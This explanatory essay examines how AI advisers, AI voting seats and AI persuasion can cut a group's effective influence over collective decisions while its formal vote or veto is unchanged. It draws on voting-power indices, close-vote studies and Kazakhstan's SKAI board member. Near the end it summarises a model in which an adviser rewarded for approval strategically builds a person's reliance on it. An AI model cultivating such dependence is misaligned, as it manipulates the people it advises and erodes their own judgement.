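# How AI can reduce a group's influence over collective decisions while its vote or veto stays intact

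## What it means to keep a right and lose influence

In a collective decision, a procedure turns the participants' inputs into a single result for all of them. Electorates choose governments this way, company boards approve budgets, and unions and employers settle wages. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes its field as the study of how individual inputs, such as votes, preferences and judgments, turn into collective outputs.

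A participant in a collective decision has a formal right if the rules grant it a vote, a veto, or a right to be consulted before others decide. Its effective influence is its capacity to change the result, given how everyone else behaves. Its outcome is what it ends up with once the decision is final. The same terms apply to a group, such as a workforce or a region, whose members want roughly the same thing.

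*Voting Methods*, an introduction to the theory of voting, illustrates the problem of fair choice with friends who disagree about where to eat. A similar example shows that a person's right to vote, her influence and the outcome can each change without the other two. Suppose five friends vote every Friday between a Thai and an Italian restaurant, and one of them, Mara, always wants Thai food. At first the other four split evenly, so Mara's vote decides. Then one of the two Italian voters switches to Thai. The group now goes to the Thai restaurant however Mara votes, so she has lost her influence, although she still has her vote and gets the same dinner. Later, two of the others switch to Italian, which leaves three of the four against her. Her vote still changes nothing, but the group now eats Italian food, so only the outcome has changed. If the friends had instead taken away Mara's vote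 while the others favoured Thai food three to one, she would have lost only the right, because she already had no influence and the group would still have gone to the Thai restaurant.

Mara lost her influence even though the friends' rule stayed the same. In *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) assess a voter's position using both the voting rule and the voters' behaviour, which they describe by giving each possible pattern of votes a probability. A change in behaviour can therefore leave a vote with no effect, even if the rule does not change.

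Political theorists disagree about what to call Mara's situation in the weeks when she gets Thai food without having affected the choice. Brian Barry would call her lucky, on an account that Lukes and Haglund set out and criticise in *Power and Luck* (2005). He defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a study of voting rules for the European Union's Council of Ministers, expresses Barry's idea as an identity. Under any voting rule and any voting behaviour, the chance of getting the result you voted for equals the chance of getting it and being crucial to it, plus the chance of getting it without being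 crucial. A group that watches only its results can therefore miss a fall in its influence, because luck may rise by as much as decisiveness falls.

Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's approach, defines power so that it does not depend on other people's preferences. On his definition, Mara lost no power when her friend came to favour curry, because her vote would decide the outcome again if the others divided. Effective influence is closer to Barry's decisiveness, which does depend on what others want and do. It is the more useful notion for AI because, if a system permanently shifts the other votes, the group keeps a power that it could use only in circumstances that no longer arise.

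### A council of seven seats

A hypothetical council with seven seats illustrates the mechanisms. It decides on staffing, pay and equipment in a large organisation, and it adopts a proposal when at least four members vote for it. Three of the seats represent the workforce. Those three members cannot pass a proposal alone or block one that the other four all support. With one ally, they can pass or block any proposal. Their influence therefore depends on how four people they do not control vote, and it can change considerably from one year to the next without any change to the council's charter.

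For a body like this one, AI deployment means using systems that advise members, cast votes, write to officials, negotiate, or do work that the organisation used to employ people to do. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a handbook overview, describes uses at every stage of a decision, from finding out what people want, through choosing a proxy for a voter, to designing the voting rule. None of this requires a system with aims of its own. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of much more extreme dangers, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe that a system can have dangerous consequences without being conscious or hostile. Its effects depend on its abilities and permissions, the people who use it, and the safeguards around it.

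### Where influence can be lost

This loss of influence is easiest to see in the count of votes. If the four other members of the council begin to vote alike, the workforce members can't find an ally among them and lose every vote on which they disagree with the four. The four can form such a bloc without any agreement, just by following the same source. An AI system can also hold a seat itself. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), an announcement by Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, introduced an AI system called SKAI as an independent member of the fund's board with voting rights, and Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page lists it beside the human directors. Adding a voting seat doesn't take away any director's vote, but it changes how that vote can affect the outcome.

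AI systems could also vote for people who stay at home. When the Swiss town of Aarau held a vote on which local projects to fund, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible residents took part. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports a simulation of 363 scenarios, covering such budget votes and national elections, in which more than 50,000 AI personas estimated how abstaining voters would have chosen. If Aarau had counted an estimated ballot for every absent resident, these ballots would have outnumbered the real ones by more than seven to one. Under the voting methods that the simulation's designers call fair, wrong estimates did not significantly change which projects won, and the personas helped keep projects among the winners that would otherwise have dropped out. Whether artificial ballots dilute a group's influence or restore it depends on which absent voters they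 represent, how accurately they estimate those voters' choices, and which voting method is used.

The other voters' opinions and information also matter, because the workforce members always need a fourth vote. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a model of firms to show how someone can hold the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. A boss may always overrule her subordinate, and with some probability she learns enough about the available projects to pick her own favourite. If she learns nothing and the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice could turn out worse. She then keeps formal authority while he has what the paper calls real authority, and this happens more often the more overloaded she is. If the boss is a council member and the subordinate is an AI adviser, the workforce's representatives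 must win over a colleague who has not studied the question and already has a recommendation.

Summaries of what people want can also reduce a group's influence. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, explain that some online platforms treat a statement as representative if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. By that standard, a demand that only the workforce shares would score poorly, even if every worker held it. Revel and Pénigaud recommend using such summaries to aid reflection and warn against using them to settle binding decisions.

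Advice can also weaken the person who receives it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who consults an AI adviser repeatedly. It measures disempowerment as what the person could have attained without an adviser minus what they can expect to attain by continuing the relationship, both judged by their original goals. In the model, what the person can secure without relying on the adviser's messages may shrink even though those goals stay the same. This result is theoretical and depends on an assumption about how the relationship develops. The index also includes the benefits of an adviser that is actually benevolent.

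Some collective decisions need agreement instead of a majority, as when a workforce and an employer bargain over pay. What each side will accept depends on its fallback, meaning its position if talks fail. A strike works by making the employer's fallback worse, and it works less well if the employer can get the job done some other way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about unions as part of a much wider argument about societies that come to need less human labour. There is less evidence from actual strikes. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026), a study of technology in labour disputes, describes a leaked email in which administrators at Boston University suggested using generative AI to give feedback and run discussions during a strike by graduate workers. After protests, the university denied any plan to replace strikers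 with AI, and the study found no evidence that it had done so. A firmer case in the same study involves a learning management system, the software that holds a course's materials. Teachers who keep their materials on paper can withhold most of them during a strike, but they may not be able to if the materials are on a platform the employer controls. The study adds that in most other disputes, an employer able to replace strikers with AI would probably do so well before a walkout. If so, records of strikes will not capture much of the leverage that workers lose.

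A veto can only preserve the status quo, and it applies only to the proposals its wording covers. *Success versus decisiveness* illustrates the first limit with a body that must be unanimous. A member's "no" always prevails there, but a "yes" becomes less likely to succeed as the body grows, if every pattern of votes is equally likely. The second limit would matter if the council's charter gave the workforce seats a veto over dismissals. Those seats could not stop the organisation from leaving vacancies open and passing the work to software, if the charter treated that as ordinary management. Existing protections have similar gaps. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the 2023 agreement of the Writers Guild of America, the American screenwriters' union, under which companies may not use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay and may not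 require writers to use AI. A studio that commissions fewer scripts breaks neither rule.

Two sides with the same rights and equally good fallbacks can still come away with very different terms, because one of them negotiates better. Human negotiators already vary in quality, and AI delegates, agents that negotiate or vote on behalf of people and organisations, may add new differences because some can afford better ones than others. Understanding the other side's systems also helps a side negotiate. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* notes that individual workers rarely have the expertise or bargaining power to challenge a complex system alone. Spain's Riders Law responds to this problem by entitling worker representatives to information about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions and employment. This information is most useful to representatives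 who can interpret it. A capable AI delegate might help them do so, so AI could narrow the gap in negotiating ability as well as widen it.

### The claim, and the separate question of harm

The claim is that deploying AI can reduce a group's influence over collective decisions while leaving its vote, veto or right of consultation unchanged. Supporting this claim requires comparing the group's ability to change results with and without the AI system, under the same formal rights. Showing that AI is present in a decision process is not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that delegation alone does not establish the disempowerment of humanity as a whole, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

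Losing influence does not necessarily harm a group. The uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model gives up control when she approves her subordinate's proposal, but she expects to do better than if she chose blindly. Mara also kept her dinner despite losing her influence. Other groups may lose both their influence and the outcome they wanted, and some may have had more influence than they were entitled to. Whether a group has been harmed therefore depends on the baseline used to judge its present position.

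Lukes and Haglund would resist such a clean separation. They argue that every conception of power carries a moral and political viewpoint, and that apparently neutral vocabulary can hide what matters most. Their main example is Dowding's description of capitalists as "systematically lucky", which they think hides the political choices that gave capitalists more or less power in particular countries. Their objection is strong when someone has to explain why a group lost influence. If the four other members of the council all come to rely on one adviser, a measure of the workforce's influence will show the fall but not who chose the adviser or why. One can still establish the fall first and argue about responsibility afterwards.

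## How voting influence is measured, especially in close contests

Most measures of voting influence are based on whether a voter is pivotal. A voter is pivotal, or decisive, if the result would change when that voter alone switched sides. Mara was pivotal while her four friends were split evenly between the two restaurants. The standard measures give different estimates of how often a voter will be pivotal.

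### Two ways to count pivotal votes

L. S. Penrose proposed a measure in 1946, and the American jurist John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in the 1960s without knowing of Penrose's work, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003) recount in *A Priori Voting Power*. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the probability that a voter is pivotal if all the others choose yes or no independently and with equal chances. In a body of n voters, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ different ways. One counts the ways in which a proposal would pass with the voter's yes and fail with her no, and then divides:

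Penrose–Banzhaf measure = (ways in which the voter is pivotal) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

On the seven-seat council, where four votes pass a proposal, a member is pivotal when exactly three of the other six vote yes. This happens in 20 of the 64 ways those six can vote, so each independent member has a measure of 20/64, or about 0.31. A general formula for equally weighted voters in Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald (2024), *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games*, gives the same number.

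If the three workforce members always vote together, the other four can vote in 16 ways. The bloc decides the result unless those four are unanimous, so it is pivotal in 14 of the 16 ways (0.875). Each of the other four is now pivotal only when the bloc is on one side and the remaining three members are all on the other, which happens in 2 of the 16 ways the bloc and those three can vote. The share of cases in which each of the four is pivotal falls from 0.31 to 0.125, even though the charter has not changed.

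The bloc's score of 0.875 is less than three times 0.3125, or about 0.94. Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding the scores of separate voters, because each score is calculated as if voters act independently. Once voters act together, one has to recalculate the score, treating them as a single voter.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. To calculate it, imagine that the voters line up in a random order to support a proposal. The voter whose support first gives it enough votes is pivotal, and the Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which a given voter has that place. The queue is a device for counting and doesn't describe how anyone votes. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, writes the index as a sum over every group of other voters that loses without the voter and wins with her. If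 s is the size of that group, then:

Shapley–Shubik index = sum of s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

On the council, seven independent members each have an index of 1/7. If the workforce members form a bloc, the queue has five places and the bloc is pivotal in the second, third or fourth, so its index is 3/5.

Both formulas count the same pivotal situations but weight them differently. Penrose and Banzhaf treat every pattern of votes as equally likely. Far more patterns produce an even split than a landslide, so even splits are common in their calculation. The Shapley–Shubik formula treats every number of supporters among the other voters, from none to all, as equally likely.

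The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can give very different results. Petróczy considers a body in which one voter holds 20 percent of the weight and 300 small voters share the rest, with a threshold of 50 percent. The Banzhaf index, rescaled so that all voters' scores add up to one, gives the large voter 99.89 percent of the total, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives it 24.92 percent. The large voter decides the outcome when between 37.5 and 62.5 percent of the small voters say yes. The Banzhaf index treats votes as independent coin flips, and 300 flips nearly always land in that range. The Shapley–Shubik index treats every level of support as equally likely, so support falls in that range only about a quarter of the time. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study of large companies by Dennis Leech, in which the Banzhaf index agreed better with expert judgments of how much power the largest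 shareholders had.

The indices also come from different ideas of power. Shapley and Shubik treated a vote as a game whose winners share a fixed prize, and their index estimates a player's expected share. Penrose asked how far a voter can influence the decision. The sociologist James Coleman objected to the prize model in 1971, because a committee usually decides whether to take an action and has no prize to divide. His objection applies to the workforce members, who want to know whether a staffing plan will pass.

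An index that measures each voter's share of a prize also can't show that everyone has lost influence. In Felsenthal and Machover's example, three voters move from majority rule to unanimity. Each voter's Penrose–Banzhaf measure falls from 1/2 to 1/4, while any reasonable index of shares stays at 1/3. Rescaling the Banzhaf scores to sum to 1 creates the same problem. Ireland's rescaled score in the Council of the European Communities rose when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, although all ten existing members, including Ireland, became less likely to be pivotal. Comparisons over time therefore need the unscaled probability of being pivotal.

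### A vote that could never matter

From 1958 to 1972, the European Economic Community's Council had six members. Under its main weighted rule, a proposal needed 12 of 17 votes. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Luxembourg could be pivotal only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Luxembourg could therefore vote on every proposal under this rule but never change a result.

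Felsenthal and Machover calculate measures of 5/16 for France, 3/16 for Belgium and zero for Luxembourg in the same period. Luxembourg also scores zero on the Shapley–Shubik index, because it was not pivotal in any ordering of the members. It gained influence in 1973, when the Community enlarged and reset the weights, even though its share of the votes fell from one in 17 to two in 58. Felsenthal and Machover attribute its gains in such enlargements mostly to blunders in allocating the weights.

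### Success and decisiveness

Although Luxembourg had no influence, it would have been on the winning side in half of all possible votes. Felsenthal and Machover count the 64 ways in which the six members could vote and find that the result matches Luxembourg's vote in 32 of them. It matches Belgium's in 38. Success, the probability that the result goes the way one voted, therefore mixes influence with luck. Penrose separated them with a simple identity:

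success = (1 + decisiveness) ÷ 2

The identity holds because a decisive voter always gets the result she votes for. When she isn't decisive, the others have already settled the result, and her vote, treated as a fair coin flip, matches it half of the time. Belgium's decisiveness is 3/16, so it gets the result it votes for with probability 19/32, or 38 out of 64.

Felsenthal and Machover assume that all voters flip coins. The second step requires only that the voter's own choice be an even coin flip, independent of the others. Real groups often violate even this weaker assumption because they want the same things as some of the people they vote with. Suppose each of the four other council members agrees with the workforce bloc on nine proposals out of ten, independently of the rest. The bloc now gets its way more than 99.9 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent when the four flip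 coins. But the four are unanimous much more often, so the bloc's decisiveness falls from 0.875 to about 0.34. The same level of influence can also go with a much lower success rate. If the four instead disagree with the bloc nine times out of ten, its decisiveness is again about 0.34, but it gets its way in only 34 percent of votes.

### How a group loses influence when others move

In a large electorate, a voter's influence depends heavily on how strongly the others lean to one side. Suppose 1,000 people each vote yes independently with the same probability p. One additional voter is decisive only if the 1,000 split exactly 500 to 500. The probability of that split is the number of ways to choose which 500 people vote yes, multiplied by p⁵⁰⁰ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. It is about 0.025 when p is 50 percent and about 0.00017 when p is 55 percent.

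Now suppose that instead of a single voter, a group of 50 who all vote the same way joins the 1,000. A proposal needs more than half of the 1,050 votes, so at least 526. The group is decisive when between 476 and 525 of the others vote yes, because the proposal then passes with the group's support and fails without it.

| Lean of the 1,000 towards yes | Chance that one extra voter is decisive | Chance that a united group of 50 is decisive |
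|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.025 | 0.89 |
| 52 percent | 0.011 | 0.63 |
| 55 percent | 0.00017 | 0.06 |
| 60 percent | about 3 in 100 billion | about 1 in a million |

The group has the same 50 votes in every row. At a lean of 55 percent, it has lost most of its influence because the other voters' leanings changed. Those 1,000 voters cast 550 yes votes and 450 no votes on average, and 50 votes can't make up a margin of 100. At 52 percent the expected margin is 40, which the group can reverse. The contest is close for this group up to a lean of about 52.5 percent, where the expected margin equals its 50 votes and the group is decisive about half of the time. For a group of ten, the expected margin at that lean is too large to reverse. AI persuasion, a recession or a good argument could each cause such a shift.

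These figures assume that the lean is known exactly, but in practice nobody knows it exactly. Suppose a forecaster expects a lean of 50 percent, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of five points. The chance that one extra voter is decisive then falls from 0.025 to about 0.008, because the true lean is probably some distance from 50 percent. If the forecaster expects 55 percent with the same uncertainty, the chance rises from 0.00017 to about 0.005, because the true lean may be close to 50 percent.

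Uncertainty about the lean also makes the group's loss of influence look smaller. When the lean moves from 50 to 55 percent, the influence of the group of 50 falls from 0.89 to 0.06 if the lean is known, but from about 0.37 to about 0.24 if it is uncertain by five points. The first pair of figures suits a single decision with very accurate polls. The second better suits a series of decisions on which opinion varies, or one decision with imprecise polls. Anyone who claims that a technology has taken away a group's influence therefore has to state how well the lean was known, since this alone can change the measured loss from nearly total to moderate.

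Assumptions about how people vote also change how the size of the electorate affects the chance that one vote is decisive. If everyone flips a fair coin, that chance shrinks with the square root of the number of voters. If the voters' common lean toward one side is uncertain, the chance shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) traces this second rule to Good and Mayer (1975) and Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981). In a large electorate, chance differences between individual voters average out, but uncertainty about their common lean remains. The vote share therefore has nearly the same spread of possible values in a town as in a country, but the country has many more possible vote counts, of which an exact tie is only one. For a million voters and an uncertainty of five points around 50 percent,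 the chance of a decisive vote is about 8 in a million, compared with about 800 in a million for fair coin flips.

The Shapley–Shubik index is a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote in a special case of an uncertain lean, where every lean from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. In a body of 1,001 equal voters, each member's index is 1/1,001, which is the probability that the other 1,000 tie.

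### The dispute over power indices

Gelman and colleagues tested the coin-flip assumption on real elections. If voters acted independently, percentage margins would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so large states would have much closer elections than small ones. Using state results from US presidential elections between 1960 and 2000, the researchers fitted a curve in which the margin varies with a power of the number of voters. Independent voting would produce an exponent of −0.5, but the best fit was −0.16. Elections to US state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and national elections in Europe, also gave exponents closer to 0 than to −0.5.

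They attribute the gap to swings, which move many voters in the same direction at once. To check this, they removed the national swing from the presidential results and shuffled congressional districts at random into artificial states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the value expected if each voter flipped a coin. The mathematics of the index was therefore sound, but its results were wrong for elections because real voters move together.

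The error can greatly change estimates of a voter's power. According to Randolph and colleagues, Banzhaf's analysis of the 1964 electoral college gave a Californian 3.312 times as much power as a voter in the District of Columbia. Gelman and colleagues used election forecasts instead and found that the chance of casting a decisive vote hardly varied with state size, though voters in the very smallest states had a slight advantage.

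Felsenthal and Machover had answered similar criticism a year earlier. In their view, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure covers only the influence that a voter gets from the decision rule. For example, the European Union's 1995 rule gave its four largest members ten votes each, but it didn't make them equally skilled at diplomacy, and its designers didn't intend it to. Felsenthal and Machover compare this with equality before the law, which also leaves people with unequal success. Isolating the rule's contribution requires ignoring what is known about the voters' preferences and alliances.

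This reply works well for the design of institutions. Petróczy, for example, uses the Banzhaf index to find that a threshold of 58 or 59 percent would best match influence to voting weight among the 191 members of the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors. An experiment reported in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* also supports the indices under restricted conditions. Participants bargained over votes in supervised chat rooms that kept out most other political forces, and two standard indices reflected their power while their share of the votes did not. Because the design deliberately excluded those forces, the result doesn't support using the indices for elections with national swings.

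Felsenthal and Machover also claim that the measure is the best available estimate of actual influence in the long run, when nobody can predict the issues or alliances. Gelman and colleagues have the better argument on this point. They accept that a constitution should ignore the current politics of Utah or Massachusetts, but they found swings in every electoral system they examined. A general rule can therefore take swings into account and still treat all voters equally, without assuming that all combinations of their votes are equally likely.

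If AI changes how people vote while the voting rule stays the same, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure doesn't change. It can show that a group's formal position is intact, but it can't detect the influence the group has lost. The one exception is a bloc whose members always act as one. It counts as a single voter, but someone first has to establish that its members do act this way. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) describes indices that take known alliances as an input.

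Measuring a loss of effective influence requires probabilities that reflect actual behaviour. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) allows for these by defining a voter's influence as the probability that a proposal passes if she votes yes, minus the probability that it passes if she votes no. Because votes may be correlated, the calculation has to change her vote while holding the others fixed. If Luxembourg had copied the majority every time, its vote would have predicted each result perfectly. A researcher who calculated the difference from the voting records would then have given it the maximum score of 1, although it could not have changed a single decision.

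In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) measure a voter's influence by looking at one pattern of other people's votes at a time. A voter is decisive if both yes and no are still possible results given that pattern, and she has no influence if only one is. They think this overcomes the opposition between power under the rules and actual power. Analysts can agree on whether a voter is decisive in a given pattern and still disagree about how likely each pattern is, as Gelman and colleagues did with Felsenthal and Machover.

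### What results just past a threshold can reveal

These calculations all hold the other votes fixed while one voter or group switches, but in a real contest the other side may be able to respond. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 other voters favour a proposal and the group of 50 opposes it. The group is decisive by the definition above, and the proposal is 26 votes short. If its sponsor can see the running count and persuade 26 opponents to switch before voting closes, it passes anyway.

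Records of many votes can show whether someone regularly intervenes to change close results. Without such intervention, results just above a threshold should be about as common as results just below it, because many separate decisions and some random error determine each total. A sharp jump in frequency at the threshold suggests that one side can tell when it is about to lose and can act to prevent it.

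Listokin found such a jump in *Management Always Wins the Close Ones* (2007), a study of shareholder votes at more than 2,700 companies between 1997 and 2004. Most of the proposals came from management, on matters such as stock options for executives and directors, and they usually passed easily. Among proposals that needed a simple majority of the votes cast, management won 47 with between 50 and 51 percent support and lost only five with between 49 and 50 percent. Within half a point of the threshold it won 28 and lost two, and within three points it won 100 and lost 15. Listokin used results between 53 and 70 percent to estimate what a smooth distribution would look like near 50 percent, and found that the probability of such an uneven split arising by chance was less than one in a billion.

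Management decides which proposals to put to a vote, so it should win more often than it loses. Listokin argues that this can't explain a jump at exactly 50 percent, because management usually commits to a proposal weeks before the vote and many shareholders vote in the last days. He also found no comparable jump in the results for shareholders' proposals, most of which were only advisory, so that passing 50 percent had no binding effect. This makes it unlikely that shareholders' own preferences cause the jump, and suggests that management does something to influence the result when it needs a majority. In the version published in 2008, Listokin concludes that management at some point obtains very accurate information about the likely result and uses it to influence the vote.

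The shareholders kept their votes throughout, but management also had access to running totals, company money for campaigning, and an agent who counted the votes. Management's opponents had to pay for their own campaigns and usually couldn't see how the vote was going. In the closest contests, where shareholders' votes should have mattered most, management could respond to those votes as they came in.

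The jump alone doesn't show how management wins close votes. Listokin considers campaigning, trading favours for votes, selective counting, and choosing when to close the poll, and he suspects that several contribute. His tests of some explanations were weak. For instance, brokers used to vote shares for clients who gave no instructions, and they mostly supported management. After a rule change in mid-2003 ended this for many pay plans, management still won ten of eleven close votes on executive pay, but eleven votes are too few for a firm conclusion. Companies with weaker governance were no more likely than others to win close votes, which doesn't support misconduct as an explanation.

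Babenko, Choi and Sen (2022) estimate in *Management (of) Proposals* that about 65 percent of management proposals heading for a narrow defeat end with a different outcome. Adjourning meetings and campaigning selectively are among the methods they identify. Only 115 of the 12,917 votes on management proposals in Listokin's data fell within three percentage points of a simple majority of votes cast, and neither study implies that most corporate votes are affected.

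Vote counts near the threshold don't reveal every kind of influence. Shareholders who expect management to win every close vote may never start a campaign, as Listokin points out, and management may withdraw a proposal that it expects to lose. Results also cluster just past 50 percent only if extra support is hard enough to gain that the winning side stops once it has a majority. If persuasion became so easy that a sponsor could raise support from 48 percent to 60 as easily as to 51, its victories would look like those of ordinary popular proposals.

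## AI systems that vote and members who follow AI advice

The Kazakh fund Samruk-Kazyna, which holds about $96 billion in assets (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*), gave the AI system SKAI a voting seat on its board. SKAI joined the board, which Kazakhstan's prime minister chairs, on 26 September 2025. It uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and runs on servers without access to the open internet. According to a government account of its first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), SKAI holds all the board's documents since 2008 and generates a recommendation and a decision on each agenda item.

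That meeting took place on 17 October 2025, according to the date on Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). SKAI presented procurement figures, including a 75 percent rise in purchases from domestic producers, to 721 billion tenge. The government's account mentions no votes. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, gave more detail in a January 2026 briefing, reported in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). By then SKAI had taken part in six board meetings with three to seven questions each, or 18 to 42 questions in all. It had given a conclusion on every question and, like the other members, had voted "for" on practically all of them.

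Near-unanimous voting makes SKAI's influence hard to judge. If every member votes yes, the proposal would have passed without SKAI's vote, but its conclusions might still have persuaded directors who would otherwise have objected. Neither account reports whether the directors read those conclusions before voting, or how anyone voted on the few questions that were not unanimous.

SKAI's right to the seat is also in doubt. In January 2026 TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported on a letter in which Kazakhstan's financial regulator said that only a natural person can be a director of a joint-stock company, including a state-owned one. An association of minority shareholders had published the letter. Samruk-Kazyna nevertheless kept SKAI on its list of directors, which also includes a member who joined in April 2026. In December 2026 President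 Tokayev criticised ineffective boards at the fund and gave the government a month to prepare a reform. Kemelova's report on his remarks doesn't mention SKAI, and it is unclear whether SKAI will keep the seat.

### The effect of one extra vote

Adding a voter doesn't always reduce the others' influence. Suppose a proposal needs a strict majority, the chair has no casting vote, and members vote as if by independent coin flips. On a board of eight, a proposal needs five votes, so a member is pivotal when exactly four of the other seven vote yes, which happens in 35 of 128 cases. With a ninth voter, the threshold is still five, and a member is pivotal when exactly four of the other eight vote yes. This happens in 70 of 256 cases, the same proportion. The ninth vote removes some situations in which a member was pivotal and creates equally many new ones.

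Adding an eighth voter to a board of seven reduces the other members' influence, because the threshold rises from four votes to five. Each member's chance of casting the deciding vote falls from 20/64 (about 0.31) to 35/128 (about 0.27).

The effect of SKAI's seat therefore depends on whether the fund's published total of eight directors includes it, and it does. Samruk-Kazyna's own report lists seven people and SKAI. Two notices from Kazakhstan's stock exchange (KASE) support this count. *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) gives a board of six after the government removed a director on 25 September, the day before SKAI joined. The government elected one more person in December, and *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) then reported a board of "eight people", a total that must include SKAI.

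SKAI thus joined a board of six as its seventh voter, which left each director's chance of being pivotal unchanged at 0.31. Now that a seventh person has joined, the chance is 0.27 with SKAI's seat and would be 0.31 without it, if the assumptions above hold. The effect would be larger if the chair had a casting vote, because an eighth voter makes ties possible. SKAI's seat would then lower an ordinary director's chance of being pivotal from 40/128 to 30/128 and raise that of the chair, the prime minister, from 40/128 to 70/128.

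### Members who follow the same adviser

A shared adviser can have a far larger effect than an extra seat. On the seven-seat council, the workforce bloc is decisive in 14 of 16 cases if the other four members vote independently. If all four follow the recommendations of one AI adviser, they have enough votes to pass anything without the bloc. The workforce's influence then falls to zero, and whoever determines the adviser's recommendations decides every question.

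Partial reliance has a smaller effect. Let r be the share of questions on which all four follow the adviser, and suppose they vote independently on the rest. The workforce can be decisive only on the rest, so its influence is:

0.875 × (1 − r)

At r = 0.5, the workforce's influence is about 0.44. The formula assumes that the four rely on the adviser for the same questions, perhaps because those are the technical ones. If each of them instead follows it on a separate, random half of the questions and flips a coin on the rest, each votes the adviser's way three times out of four. All four vote alike 32 percent of the time, so the workforce's influence is 0.68.

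| How the four other members vote | Chance that the workforce bloc is decisive |
|---|---|
| All independently | 0.875 |
| Each follows one adviser on a separate half of the questions | 0.68 |
| Two follow one adviser and two follow another, unrelated one | 0.50 |
| Three follow one adviser and the fourth decides alone | 0.50 |
| All follow one adviser on the same half of the questions | 0.44 |
| All always follow one adviser | 0 |

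These figures don't include the influence that the workforce's representatives could have through the adviser. If they can submit evidence to it, and the evidence changes its recommendation, they move four votes at once. They might find that easier than persuading a sceptical colleague. But the charter that guarantees their three votes gives them no right to submit evidence, and the organisation may choose which documents the adviser receives.

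### Formal and real authority

Council members with little time have a good reason to follow an adviser that has studied the question. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a member keeps formal authority but gives up real authority. A simplified version of their 1997 model shows how much she gives up. Let E be the probability that she learns enough to judge a question herself, and e the probability that the adviser does. The adviser effectively decides when it is informed and she is not, which happens with probability:

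(1 − E) × e

Suppose a conscientious member has a human assistant, with E at 0.6 and e at 0.5. She decides 60 percent of questions herself, the assistant effectively decides 20 percent, and neither knows enough about the remaining 20 percent. An AI adviser then replaces the assistant and raises e to 0.95, while the member reads less and her E drops to 0.2. The adviser's share rises from 20 to 76 percent, and hers falls from 60 to 20. The better adviser accounts for only part of this change, because its share would have been 38 percent if she had kept studying as before. In Aghion and Tirole's full model, the boss chooses how much effort to put into learning about projects, and she puts in less if she expects a well-informed subordinate with similar interests.

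The member may well gain from the change, because someone informed now makes 96 percent of the decisions instead of 80 percent. Suppose a decision is worth 1 to her if it is the one she would have made with full information, and 0 otherwise. If the adviser makes that decision with probability a, her expected value goes from 0.6 + 0.2a to 0.2 + 0.76a. She gains if a is above about 0.71, even without counting the hours she saves.

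The workforce members lose influence in either case. Suppose the four others share the adviser, each becomes informed independently, and any vote not based on the adviser's recommendation is a coin flip. The workforce bloc is then decisive 81 percent of the time with the first pair of numbers and 37 percent of the time with the second. An adviser can therefore serve each of the four members well while making the three workforce members decisive much less often.

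### Reliance that grows with use

Members may also come to follow an adviser more over time. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, reliance is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes with every consultation:

reliance next time = (1 − δ) × reliance now + η × (1 − reliance now)

Here η measures how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. With illustrative values of 0.1 for η and 0.05 for δ, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice about 54 percent of the time after ten consultations, and eventually two thirds of the time. If each of the four council members separately comes to follow the same adviser two thirds of the time, the workforce's influence falls from 0.875 to about 0.52. If reliance never fades, the workforce's influence eventually falls to zero.

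The model also predicts that an adviser rewarded for approval gains from building up reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. In the paper's worked example, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, though it doesn't undo the effects of earlier advice.

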